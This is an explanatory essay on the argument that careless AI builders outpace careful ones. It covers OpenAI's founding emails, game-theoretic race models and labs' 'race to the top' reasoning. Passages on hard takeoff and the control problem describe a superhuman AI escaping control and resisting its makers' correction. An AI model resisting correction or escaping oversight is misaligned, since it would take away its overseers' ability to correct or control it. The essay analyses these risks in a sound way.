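# Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral: the argument that careless AI builders outpace careful ones

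## The argument and where it came from

Companies and governments compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and checking that a new system is safe takes time that a competitor can use to get ahead. One of the older disputes about AI risk is whether careful builders can survive that competition. In *Should AI Be Open?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) described the competition as a race between two imaginary people. "Dr. Good" knows that a badly designed AI could escape control, and she will test hers for as long as safety requires. "Dr. Amoral" doesn't worry about that and wants to finish first. Alexander argued that Dr. Amoral wins any fair race, and that a careful builder who publishes her discoveries gives up the one advantage she might have had.

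Alexander posted the essay on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 17 December 2015. He was replying to the founders of OpenAI, the organisation that later made ChatGPT. The founders, a group of Silicon Valley entrepreneurs and researchers, had announced OpenAI six days earlier. It began as a nonprofit, and they said they would give their work away.

### What OpenAI's founders wanted

The founders' main worry was Google, which had recently bought the British laboratory DeepMind. According to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026), Sam Altman and Elon Musk started OpenAI in large part to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most mental work) before Google and its AI chief, Demis Hassabis. Associated Press' *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) quotes Musk's later testimony that Google had "all the money, all the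 computers and all the talent" and that he had wanted a "counterpoint". In a November 2015 email, included among the court exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), he proposed calling the new laboratory "Freemind", as the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

These founders planned to make AI safe by spreading it widely. In June 2015, Altman proposed to Musk that they build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future and the one that seemed safest. The founders feared a single all-powerful system under one owner, and they expected openness to prevent it.

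Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. This public promise had no exceptions, but he was already planning some in private. In October 2015 he suggested to Musk a Safety Board that would hold a "second key" for the release of anything dangerous. A month later, in an email that OpenAI (2024) has since published, he wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety. The email alone doesn't establish that the final bylaws contained this clause. Accounts of the founding certificate differ. The Verge quotes a promise to distribute the technology for the public benefit "when applicable", while Public Notice's *Musk aims to kneecap OpenAI with Altman trollsuit* quotes a promise to "open source" it, also "when applicable". Either wording left room for exceptions.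 But the emails stayed private for years, and Alexander was responding to the public promise.

### From Dr. Evil to Dr. Amoral

Levy had asked Musk and Altman, "If I'm Dr. Evil and I use it, won't you be empowering me?" Musk said the founders had debated this quite a bit. Altman replied that many AIs, used by many people, would restrain the occasional bad actor.

Alexander objected to the word "use". Both the question and the answer depend on whoever holds a superhuman AI being able to direct it, and he thought nobody knew how to do that. A Dr. Evil who could make the first superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) follow his orders would have solved the problem that worried Alexander most. Alexander wrote, only partly joking, that the right response to such news would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory". He feared an AI that nobody controls, which a person with ordinary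 motives can build by accident.

So he replaced the villain with Dr. Amoral. The name is a little misleading, because Dr. Amoral need not wish anyone harm. He could be a conscientious engineer who thinks talk of runaway AI is silly. By definition, he is in a hurry and doesn't worry about losing control, while Dr. Good understands the danger and is willing to wait. Her name is partly a pun on I. J. Good, the British mathematician who speculated in the 1960s about machines that could surpass their makers.

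Those definitions don't cover a builder who understands the danger but presses on anyway because a rival might get there first. Alexander came close to describing such a builder at the end of the essay. From talking to people in the field, he had the impression that various Dr. Amorals were rushing ahead faster than anyone had expected, so it was unclear how a Dr. Good could keep up and stay careful. OpenAI looked to him "like an act of desperation", a gamble by worried people who needed to get ahead. He noted that several of its backers had read the same books on AI risk as he had.

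### The steps of the argument

Set out in order, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Whoever finishes first settles the outcome. If Dr. Good does, the world gets an AI that protects human values. If Dr. Amoral does, it gets one with no concern for people, which will probably cut their future short.
2. Building an AI without worrying about its behaviour is faster and easier than building one and then spending years on tests.
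3. Dr. Amoral therefore wins any fair race.
4. The hope was for an unfair one. The smartest researchers would see what was at stake and join Dr. Good, and their talent would make up for the time she spent on testing.
5. Publication destroys that hope. Suppose Dr. Good's team works out how to build a superintelligence, and holds off until it has done the safety work, but posts its findings on the internet in the meantime. Dr. Amoral downloads them, runs the system on his own computers and finishes while she is still testing.

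The second and third steps also appear formally in a mathematical model of rival teams. The fifth step is aimed at OpenAI and cancels the fourth. Having the best researchers helps a builder make discoveries, but once everyone has those discoveries, the main remaining difference between the two builders is how long each spends on safety. The careless builder by definition spends less time on it and so is ahead.

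Alexander extended the argument beyond a race between two people. Open release, he wrote, means "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research". Anyone who has the plans can use them to run an AI at full power, and the least cautious person will do it first. It doesn't help much if nearly everyone else is careful, and the more people have the plans, the more reckless the most reckless of them is likely to be.

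The essay opens with a parable that makes the same point. Some well-meaning people in the 1920s fear that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb, because uranium is scarce. Their physicists find a design that needs no uranium and that anyone can assemble from the parts of a Model T Ford. Its one defect is that a slight mistake in assembly blows up the hemisphere. The well-meaning people declare the monopoly problem solved and send instructions to every household, and within a week mistakes in assembly have destroyed both hemispheres. The disaster requires no malice, only a device that is easy to copy and hard to build correctly, and Alexander feared AI would have both properties.

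### What Dr. Good publishes

In step five, Alexander has Dr. Good release "all the basic principles of AI" on the internet, and then calls them "the plans". These are findings about how to build a capable system. They could hardly include how to make one safe, since she has yet to do that work, so the argument gives no reason to keep safety techniques secret. Publishing a testing method might even help, if it were easy enough for Dr. Amoral to bother with, though Alexander doesn't discuss this.

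Later in the essay, Alexander imagines the release of a working program instead of a set of principles. Dr. Good is still testing the program, which is about as intelligent as an animal, when someone makes it universally available. This helps a rival more than the principles would, because he no longer has to do the engineering and only needs somewhere to run the program. The nearest present-day equivalent is a model with open weights. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. When a developer releases them, anyone with enough hardware can run the model and alter it. In 2015 people, including Alexander and the founders he was criticising, used "open source" loosely for papers, code and trained models alike, although how much a release helps a careless builder depends a good deal on which of these it contains.

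### Hard takeoff and the control problem

Alexander named two assumptions behind his case. A **hard takeoff** is a jump from weak to far-above-human AI that happens too fast for anyone to react. The **control problem** is the difficulty of making a very capable AI do what its builders intend and accept correction when it doesn't. He took both from writers on AI risk, chiefly the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

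In his picture of a hard takeoff, an AI is as clever as a cow on the first of January. By the first of February it has settled whether P = NP, a famous open question in computer science, and begun building a ring around the sun. He gave two main reasons for taking this seriously. The first is that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but people then went from spears to nuclear weapons in some tens of thousands. He proposed a rough scale of intelligence by evolutionary effort, with nematode worms at 1, cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and modern humans at 100. Nearly everything of practical interest happens in the last small fraction of that scale. The second reason is that the limits on human brain size, such as the width of the birth canal, don't apply to computers. Once researchers have the basic principles, getting from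 cow to human intelligence and beyond may be a matter of adding zeros to the number of simulated neurons.

The evolutionary argument is only a loose analogy. Alexander made up the scale as an illustration, and much of the progress from spears to nuclear weapons came from people accumulating knowledge, with little change in their brains. He admitted that he had no room to do the arguments justice. Some people inside OpenAI agreed with the point about hardware. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led its research, wrote to Musk in July 2017 that the earliest and simplest ideas about AI had been right all along and had needed modern hardware to work. This was in another of the emails that OpenAI released. He predicted that in as little as four years a single overnight experiment might use enough computing power to give "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", provided somebody had found the right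 algorithm, which he expected to take two to four years more. This is a fairly pure statement of the hard-takeoff idea, which Alexander had accused OpenAI of ignoring. No overnight run produced AGI on that schedule.

On control, Alexander began with the programmer's complaint that computers do what you tell them to do, not what you meant. Google Maps still occasionally suggested driving over the edge of a canyon, even after Google's engineers had worked on it for years and tens of millions of people had in effect tested it. Google can patch a map, but an AI more powerful than its makers might understand that they had intended something else and still not want to change. He compared this to how humans would fight aliens who said they had created us, had mistakenly left out a gene that would make us eat our children, and now wanted to insert it.

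The two assumptions create a bigger problem together than either does alone. If the jump is quick, Dr. Good has to do her testing on the weak system, because there will be no time afterwards. But good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence about a strong one, which has many more options, so the testing has to be long and thorough. Throughout that testing, her system is a short step from superintelligence, and if she has released it, anyone else can take that step.

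The argument depends on AI progress being fast and AIs being hard to control. Alexander conceded that if progress is slow and control is easy, OpenAI's approach makes sense, since the world would probably end up with many roughly equal systems and the real worry would be who owned them. If progress is fast and control is easy, Dr. Evil becomes a real danger again, which Alexander took as a reason not to give him the research. Alexander said almost nothing about the remaining case, in which progress is slow and control stays hard. He supposed that slow progress would give people time to adjust their AIs until the AIs cooperated, so the essay has no ready answer for someone who expects control to stay hard through years of gradual improvement.

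Alexander also saw little benefit in openness as a safeguard against concentrated power. Microsoft had once looked like a permanent monopolist, but Apple and Google overtook it. Governments can break up or regulate companies. The United States was for a time the only country with nuclear weapons, and after using two of them it mostly failed to press its advantage. Alexander thought even a world run by Google would be far better than extinction.

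The founders would have disagreed most on this point. In 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote in an email on The Verge's list that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be nearly as bad as extinction will find Alexander's trade-off a much closer call than he did, even if they accept every step of his argument about the race.

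### The emails of January 2016

Alexander's essay reached OpenAI's leaders within about two weeks. On 2 January 2016, someone wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem" and might increase the risk to the world. The writer linked to the essay for "some of the more obvious points" and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

Hassabis sent the message, but copies that circulated before 2026 had his name blacked out. The Verge lists the email chain, made public on 1 May 2026, as Exhibit 516 in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, and names Hassabis as the message's author. His name is also in the header of the full text in Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026).

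Musk forwarded it to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied with a summary of the essay that was more concise than the original. He assumed a hard takeoff in which unsafe AI is the easier kind to build. If OpenAI gave all its work away, an unscrupulous person with enough computing hardware could then use that work to build an unsafe AI without much trouble. He did not dispute the argument, and concluded that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, it would "make sense to start being less open". He took the name "OpenAI" to mean that people should share in the benefits of AI once it existed, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup" less than an hour after Hassabis's message.

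Sutskever's version differs from Alexander's in two ways. Alexander's Dr. Amoral simply has a supercomputer, while Sutskever made the hardware an explicit condition, which limits the possible Dr. Amorals to people who can get a great deal of it. Sutskever also wanted to keep publishing for the time being. He wrote that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

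That reason bears directly on the fourth step, because Alexander hoped the best researchers would gather on the careful side, and Sutskever thought openness would attract them. In December, while drafting the launch announcement with Altman, Musk had likewise written that its "whole point" was "to attract top talent". So the founders proposed to use openness to recruit Dr. Good's team and to give it up before it helped Dr. Amoral. This plan is difficult to time because somebody has to notice that the dangerous stage is near before the decisive findings are published, and a hard takeoff, which Sutskever had just taken as his premise, gives the least warning.

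OpenAI released Sutskever's email in March 2024 to answer Musk's charge that it had become a closed subsidiary of Microsoft. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) reported the email as evidence that Musk had accepted early on that OpenAI would share less. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reported that the lawsuit ended in May 2026, when a jury found that Musk had filed too late and the judge dismissed the case.

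Hassabis was not a neutral correspondent. He ran the laboratory that OpenAI existed to challenge, and the argument for secrecy suits whoever is ahead. Google also had its own reasons to dislike a campaign for open AI. In May 2016 Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to speak to him, apparently because they feared that OpenAI would persuade the public that closed AI was wrong. None of this counts against the reasoning, which Sutskever accepted on its merits even though he was on the other side of the rivalry.

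Two years later Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, made a commercial version of the same point to Musk. He wrote that a laboratory unable to compete seriously with Google might be making things worse by still publishing its research, because Google could easily copy any advance and use it at a scale OpenAI could not afford.

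## Why the careless builder is expected to win

The second and third steps of Alexander's argument were that skipping safety work is faster, and that the careless builder therefore wins a fair race. Two years before his essay, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled both steps mathematically in *Racing to the precipice*. They calculated how much safety each of several teams would give up to build the first powerful AI. Their result is stronger than Alexander's in one respect, because it doesn't need a Dr. Amoral. All of their teams know that a careless AI could cause a disaster and want to avoid one, yet in many versions of the race they skimp on safety anyway. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a similar case in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, when they warn the United States against trying to beat China to AGI.

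### A race among people who fear disaster

In the model, each team has a capability c, a number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions don't affect the outcome, because those teams never run their AIs.

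The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. Taking every precaution lowers a team's score by one point. If μ is 10, one point is small beside the usual differences in skill, so a good team can take every precaution and still win. If μ is 0.5, a hopeless team that takes no precautions beats a brilliant team that takes all of them.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams don't mind who wins when e = 0, but as e rises to 1, a rival's success becomes as bad to them as a disaster.

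Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. That sounds odd, but they thought it close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but didn't know how hard AI would be or which approach would work. All n teams are then in the same position, so they all pick the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

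- Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
- It might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium, the gain and the loss balance, so se/μ = 1/n and s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is greater than 1, the teams choose total safety.

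Teams are less careful when they dislike each other more, when skill matters less, and when there are more of them. Each extra rival makes a team less likely to win, so it has less to lose, but taking less care still raises its chance of winning by as much as before.

If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a limit of 1. A weak team takes more risk than a strong one, because it would probably lose if it were careful.

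If every team knows every team's capability, only the top two teams matter. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety below the leader's by more than Δ, the gap in capability between them. Its AI would then work with probability just under s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety, whereas letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety the leader can choose without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake.

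The table shows the risk of disaster these formulas give in a few cases. Armstrong and colleagues plotted their curves over a range of μ and didn't claim that any value was realistic, so the percentages are useful for comparing races but not as forecasts.

| Teams | Enmity e | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
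| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

### Why knowing your rivals can make it worse

In this model, teams behave most safely when they don't know where they stand, though most people would guess the opposite. The first row of the table helps show why.

Two teams that don't know either team's capability both choose a safety level of 0.75. If each learns only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. A team with the maximum capability of 1.5 therefore still chooses 0.75, and every weaker team chooses less. When both capabilities are public, the winner's safety level equals the gap between the two teams' capabilities, which averages a third of μ, or 0.5. The risk is then slightly over 50%, because safety above 1 doesn't reduce the risk further. With five teams, the average gap between the top two falls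 to a sixth of μ, or 0.25, and the risk rises to 75%.

A team that doesn't know its position in the race has to consider that it may be well ahead, in which case cutting corners would only add danger to a race it was going to win anyway. It loses that reason for caution if it learns that the race is close.

Whether public or private knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous depends on μ and enmity. When teams know only their own capability, a dangerous result requires the winner, and therefore every team, to be weak. When capabilities are public, it requires only a close second. As μ rises, uniformly weak teams become rare much faster than close seconds, and by μ = 3 public knowledge is twice as dangerous as private knowledge. With lower enmity, private knowledge can be more dangerous, as in the third row.

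The finding also depends on the assumption that the team with the top score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to the two-team race, so that a better score only improves a team's odds. How much a small lead helps depends on a parameter they call decisiveness. When decisiveness is extremely high, their model reproduces Armstrong and colleagues' results. As it falls, public knowledge becomes safer than private knowledge, because two evenly matched teams no longer gain much by skimping on safety to get slightly ahead. Complete ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge at every level of decisiveness.

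Luck makes most of these races less dangerous, and it gives a careful builder some chance even when her score is lower. It is hard to say how decisive the real race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology refines an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers are still searching widely for something that works. They illustrate the shift from low to high with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what a bomb would take, and they pressed ahead. Frontier AI is arguably closer to the later stage now than it was when Armstrong and colleagues wrote.

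Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If every team runs risky tests during the race, the losers' precautions matter too. Each team then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes fewer precautions, and the race becomes more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues also left out time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that each team in the earlier model chooses only once, so no team can respond to what another does. A real team might start out reckless and become careful as its systems began to frighten it, or start out careful and become reckless.

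### Builders who never change

The biggest difference from Alexander's story is that Armstrong and colleagues let every team choose its level of safety, whereas Alexander's doctors have fixed characters and don't adjust to each other. Neither work includes a calculation of a race between fixed characters, so the calculation below is original, though it borrows the 2013 paper's scoring rule.

Set Dr. Good's safety at 1 and Dr. Amoral's at 0, and draw both capabilities from the same range as before. Her precautions cost her a full point, so she wins only if she is more capable than he is by more than 1. If μ is 1 or less, that can't happen and she never wins. If μ is larger, her chance is

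**(μ − 1)² / (2μ²)**

The formula comes from a square with sides of length μ, where each point represents one possible pair of capabilities. Dr. Good wins only in a triangle in one corner, whose two short sides have length μ − 1. Her chance of winning is the area of this triangle divided by the area of the square, which is about 6% at μ = 1.5, 12.5% at μ = 2 and 32% at μ = 5. As skill comes to matter more, her chance approaches 50% but never reaches it.

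In every other case Dr. Amoral wins, and because he takes no precautions, his AI is certain to cause a disaster. The risk at μ = 1.5 is therefore about 94%, compared with 25% to 52% for two teams that choose their own level of precaution. Those teams are under pressure to cut corners, but unlike Dr. Amoral, they hold back because they have something to lose. At μ = 2, increasing the number of careless builders from one to four cuts Dr. Good's chance of winning from 12.5% to 0.6%, which lends some support to Alexander's worry about the most careless person in the world.

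If the best researchers joined the careful side, as hoped, their talent would add a bonus to Dr. Good's capability. A bonus of exactly 1 makes the race even, and anything above 1 makes her the favourite. At μ = 2, a bonus of 1.5 gives her a 72% chance. Alexander's fourth step therefore sets a fairly demanding standard, because Dr. Good's researchers have to be better by enough to more than offset the whole disadvantage of being careful.

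If Dr. Good publishes and Dr. Amoral can use everything she has found, the two are equally capable. She is then exactly one point behind, and her chance of winning is zero regardless of μ or her team's talent. This is the simplest case of the fifth step. The result is this extreme partly because the scoring leaves out luck and assumes that Dr. Amoral can copy everything without penalty.

Dr. Good can sometimes make a safe AI more likely by accepting less than total safety. Suppose she chooses her safety level, s, without knowing either capability, while Dr. Amoral stays at 0. The chance of a safe AI is then s multiplied by her chance of winning, or s(μ − s)²/(2μ²). With no talent bonus, and with μ no higher than 3, this is greatest when s = μ/3. At μ = 1.5, her best safety level is 0.5, which gives an 11% chance of a safe AI, about double the chance with total safety. At μ = 1, choosing the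 best level raises the chance from zero to 7%.

So if her rival will never be careful, total caution is not the safest policy. This partly justifies the builder whom Alexander's definitions left out, who understands the danger and hurries anyway. But the justification depends on her judging her rival correctly. If her rival also fears disaster and would have responded to her caution with some of its own, she has added to the danger for no reason.

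### The same race in months

Points on a scale are hard to relate to real companies, and the argument is easier to test when restated in months. The comparison below is again original, and it needs three quantities:

- The **lead** is how long Dr. Amoral would need to reach Dr. Good's know-how unaided.
- The **safety delay** is how long she spends on testing and safety work before running or releasing a system that she could already build.
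- The **copying delay** is how long he needs to turn her published findings, or her released weights, into a working system.

The safety delay, the lead and the copying delay are all measured from when Dr. Good knows how to build the system. If she keeps her findings to herself, she finishes after the safety delay and Dr. Amoral finishes after the lead, so she wins if the safety delay is shorter. If she publishes, he can copy her, so she wins only if the safety delay is also shorter than the copying delay.

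Suppose Dr. Good has a twelve-month lead over Dr. Amoral but spends six months on safety testing, and he needs one month to copy her findings once she publishes them. If she doesn't publish, she finishes in month six, half a year ahead of him. If she publishes at the start, he finishes in month one, when she still has five months of testing left.

Publication changes the winner only when the safety delay is longer than the copying delay and shorter than the lead. Dr. Good would win either way if her testing took two weeks, and lose either way if it took eighteen months, though secrecy would then delay Dr. Amoral's success from month one to month twelve. Someone who is unsure of all three durations can estimate the probability that the safety delay falls between the other two, which is how much publishing would reduce Dr. Good's chance of winning.

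Alexander imagined Dr. Good "spending years testing" her system, and Dr. Amoral downloading the plans and flipping a switch. If testing takes years and copying takes almost no time, publication looks terrible. But Dr. Good would then also need a lead of years to win in secret, which the essay leaves in the background. If all the talent on her side gives her a lead of only a few months, the careless builder wins whether she publishes or not, and the case against openness has to rest on the extra time that secrecy provides. Someone could therefore reject Alexander's conclusion about publishing out of pessimism as well as optimism.

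The comparison is crude. It assumes Dr. Good publishes everything on a single day, while a real laboratory publishes for years and may lose its lead gradually. It also assumes Dr. Amoral has no safety delay. Even a builder who thinks runaway AI is silly will probably test his product before selling it, and Dr. Good can use that time too.

Publication might also shorten the safety delay if outsiders help with the testing, but in the worked example they would have to cut six months of work to less than one month. None of these models contains evidence about how long the two delays are in practice.

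### Publication among builders who can adjust

Publishing research helps a careless builder like Dr. Amoral, but it can also do damage among careful ones. Armstrong and colleagues used "information" to mean knowing how far along the other teams are, which is different from having their research. Published research changes the teams' capability. In the version of the model where every team knows the others' capability, the leader's safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. If the leader publishes enough for the second team to catch up, Δ and the leader's safety both fall to zero, unless the teams have no enmity at all.

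Armstrong and colleagues nonetheless listed sharing technologies or discoveries as a way to build trust and so reduce enmity. By their own formula, halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety (up to the limit of 1), but this doesn't help if the same sharing has closed the gap between the teams. Sharing safety methods would avoid the problem, as would merging the teams, which they also recommended.

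*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about publishing. In this model, each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. If every laboratory immediately publishes all its findings from this research, they all work from the same frontier, and none can get ahead by working faster. Each laboratory's research also moves all the others forward, so each bears the full danger that its research adds. The laboratories then slow down to the pace they would have agreed on.

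The two results conflict because the builders get ahead in different ways. Gan holds safety effort fixed, so a laboratory can't win by skipping it, which is Dr. Amoral's whole strategy. Gan's laboratories all count a catastrophe as a loss to themselves, but Dr. Amoral by definition gives it no thought. Universal publication might well calm a race among people who fear a catastrophe, but it does nothing to restrain someone who doesn't. Gan also accepts that real releases fall short of the ideal, since they come late, omit some research, and reach foreign rivals.

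### When everyone shares the disaster

Fear of disaster still encourages some caution in Armstrong and colleagues' race, since a team that expects to win would lose the prize in a disaster. In the May 2026 draft of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan argues that, contrary to intuition, the prospect of a bigger disaster would not frighten people more, and that no disaster would be big enough to stop them.

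Tan's players are two states, each deciding whether to deploy AGI first or let the other do so. The AGI is worth V. With probability π it does what its makers intend, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player D. Deploying costs I, and the player who comes second gets a share S of the value. The expected payoffs are:

- Going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

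The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is therefore better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however large the disaster. But going first is worth doing at all only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which rises with D. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". In that range, both players rush to deploy something that they expect to make them worse off.

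With the made-up values I = 1, π = 0.5, S = 0 and D = 10, going first beats coming second once V passes 2, but has a positive expected value only once V passes 12. At V = 6, the first player expects −3 and the second expects −5. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, which is worth 0, yet both try to go first. If the disaster is ten times worse, the lower threshold stays at 2 and the upper one rises to 102, so the suicide region grows and nobody is deterred. For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited AI accident would slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

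Dr. Good does even worse in an extension of the model where a player believes that its own AI is safer than its rival's. The player then has an extra incentive to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium" and which equals D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of success. In the example, a player who puts its own chance at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.5 will deploy at any positive value of V. The worse the disaster a player fears, the sooner it deploys. The belief doesn't have to be correct, and both players can hold it at the same time.

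This argument depends on some strong assumptions, including that the winner takes nearly everything. If the loser gets a quarter of the value, the point at which racing starts doubles from 2 to 4, and if the two share equally, neither has a reason to go first. Tan accepts this and proposes prize-sharing as a remedy. In the example, the loser would need to get about 45% of the value for the players to wait as long as a planner acting for both would want.

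Tan also compares the two payoffs at a single moment, even though safety research can raise π over time in the model. Neither player can weigh deploying now against deploying a safer system next year, which is the choice Dr. Good cares about most.

The assumption that matters most is that if one player holds back, the other is sure to deploy straight away. Holding back then doesn't reduce the danger, so the disaster term cancels. Suppose instead, in a variation that is not Tan's, that the rival deploys with probability q and that otherwise nobody does. At V = 6 and D = 10, holding back is worth −5q and going first is worth −3, so holding back is better if q is below 60%. With D = 100, the figures are −50q and −48, so holding back is better if q is below 96%. In this version, a larger disaster is a stronger deterrent to going first, as common sense would suggest.

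Tan anticipates part of this, noting that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that they modelled the choice before a race begins, while his players are already in one and take the other's acceleration for granted. This assumes the conclusion, though it may describe how governments and companies feel. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, so a pause by the leader does reduce the danger. The firms race when the risk of disaster is low. Racing stops being an equilibrium when the risk is high, and at levels in between the firms can end up either racing or not.

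The strongest version of the race argument depends on a belief about the rival, and that belief can do harm even when it is false. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that would each stop if the other did, but each finds out that the other has stopped only after a delay. Each also suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" who will never stop, which is close to Alexander's Dr. Amoral. If the suspicion is strong enough, both firms keep going until disaster is certain, even when neither is crazy.

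## The case for a careful builder who stays in front

A builder who fears disaster but expects her rivals to continue regardless can stay out of the race or try to win it carefully. The founders of several leading AI companies chose to race, arguing that careful people at the front can study the strongest systems, influence how others behave, and use any lead to test for longer.

Altman accepted the premise of this argument before OpenAI existed. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI added that policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough, so it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities.

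Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began as a similar response to OpenAI. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, all seven of its co-founders had worked at OpenAI, and they said they left to build a safety-first company from the ground up. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the current version of the company's argument from its constitution for Claude, which calls Anthropic's position "a calculated bet." Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

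Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, restated the case in October 2026 in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin had listed company actions that he saw as in tension with its safety mission, including $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on speeding up its own research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei wrote that the strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build the technology responsibly and so raises standards across the industry. He said this was "hugely more effective" when the company was at the frontier.

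As Mowshowitz explains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the phrase means setting an example and relying on market-like pressures to make rivals follow it, not building safe AI before anyone else can build unsafe AI. If that works, the careful builder doesn't have to finish first, because whoever does will have picked up some of her habits. Alexander's essay excludes this possibility because its Dr. Amoral never changes.

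Altman's premise resembles Tan's assumption that a rival is sure to go ahead, and both are weak if the rival might hold back too.

### How far in front a careful builder needs to be

Some of the claimed benefits, such as safety research, don't require first place. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge their answers. Researchers also need to see how safety methods change as models grow. Anthropic also expected that if large models are very dangerous, only people working with them could produce convincing evidence of it. In the most pessimistic scenario it considered, where nobody can make advanced AI safe, its job would be to supply that evidence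 and sound the alarm.

This argument supports having access to models near the frontier, which doesn't require having the best one. It doesn't quite support building them, since a developer could let outside researchers study its systems. Anthropic answered that research alone isn't enough, and that somebody also has to run an organisation that can quickly put new safety methods into real products.

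Anthropic admitted that safety-motivated research might speed up dangerous technology. As one precaution, it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. This was close to what Alexander had wanted from OpenAI.

A company can set norms only if its rivals pay attention, which probably depends more on its commercial weight than on having a lead. The usual example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, a pledge not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough protections. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had since released similar policies. That fits a race to the top, but Dubach (2026) points out in *Two Anthropics* that regulators' pressure on all these companies could also explain why their policies converged. The Future of Life Institute's *AI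 Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives this some support. It found that five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing competitors, so if companies do copy each other, they can also copy a retreat.

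Using a lead to be careful is more demanding, because the builder has to be ahead by longer than her safety work delays her. Anthropic has tried this at least twice.

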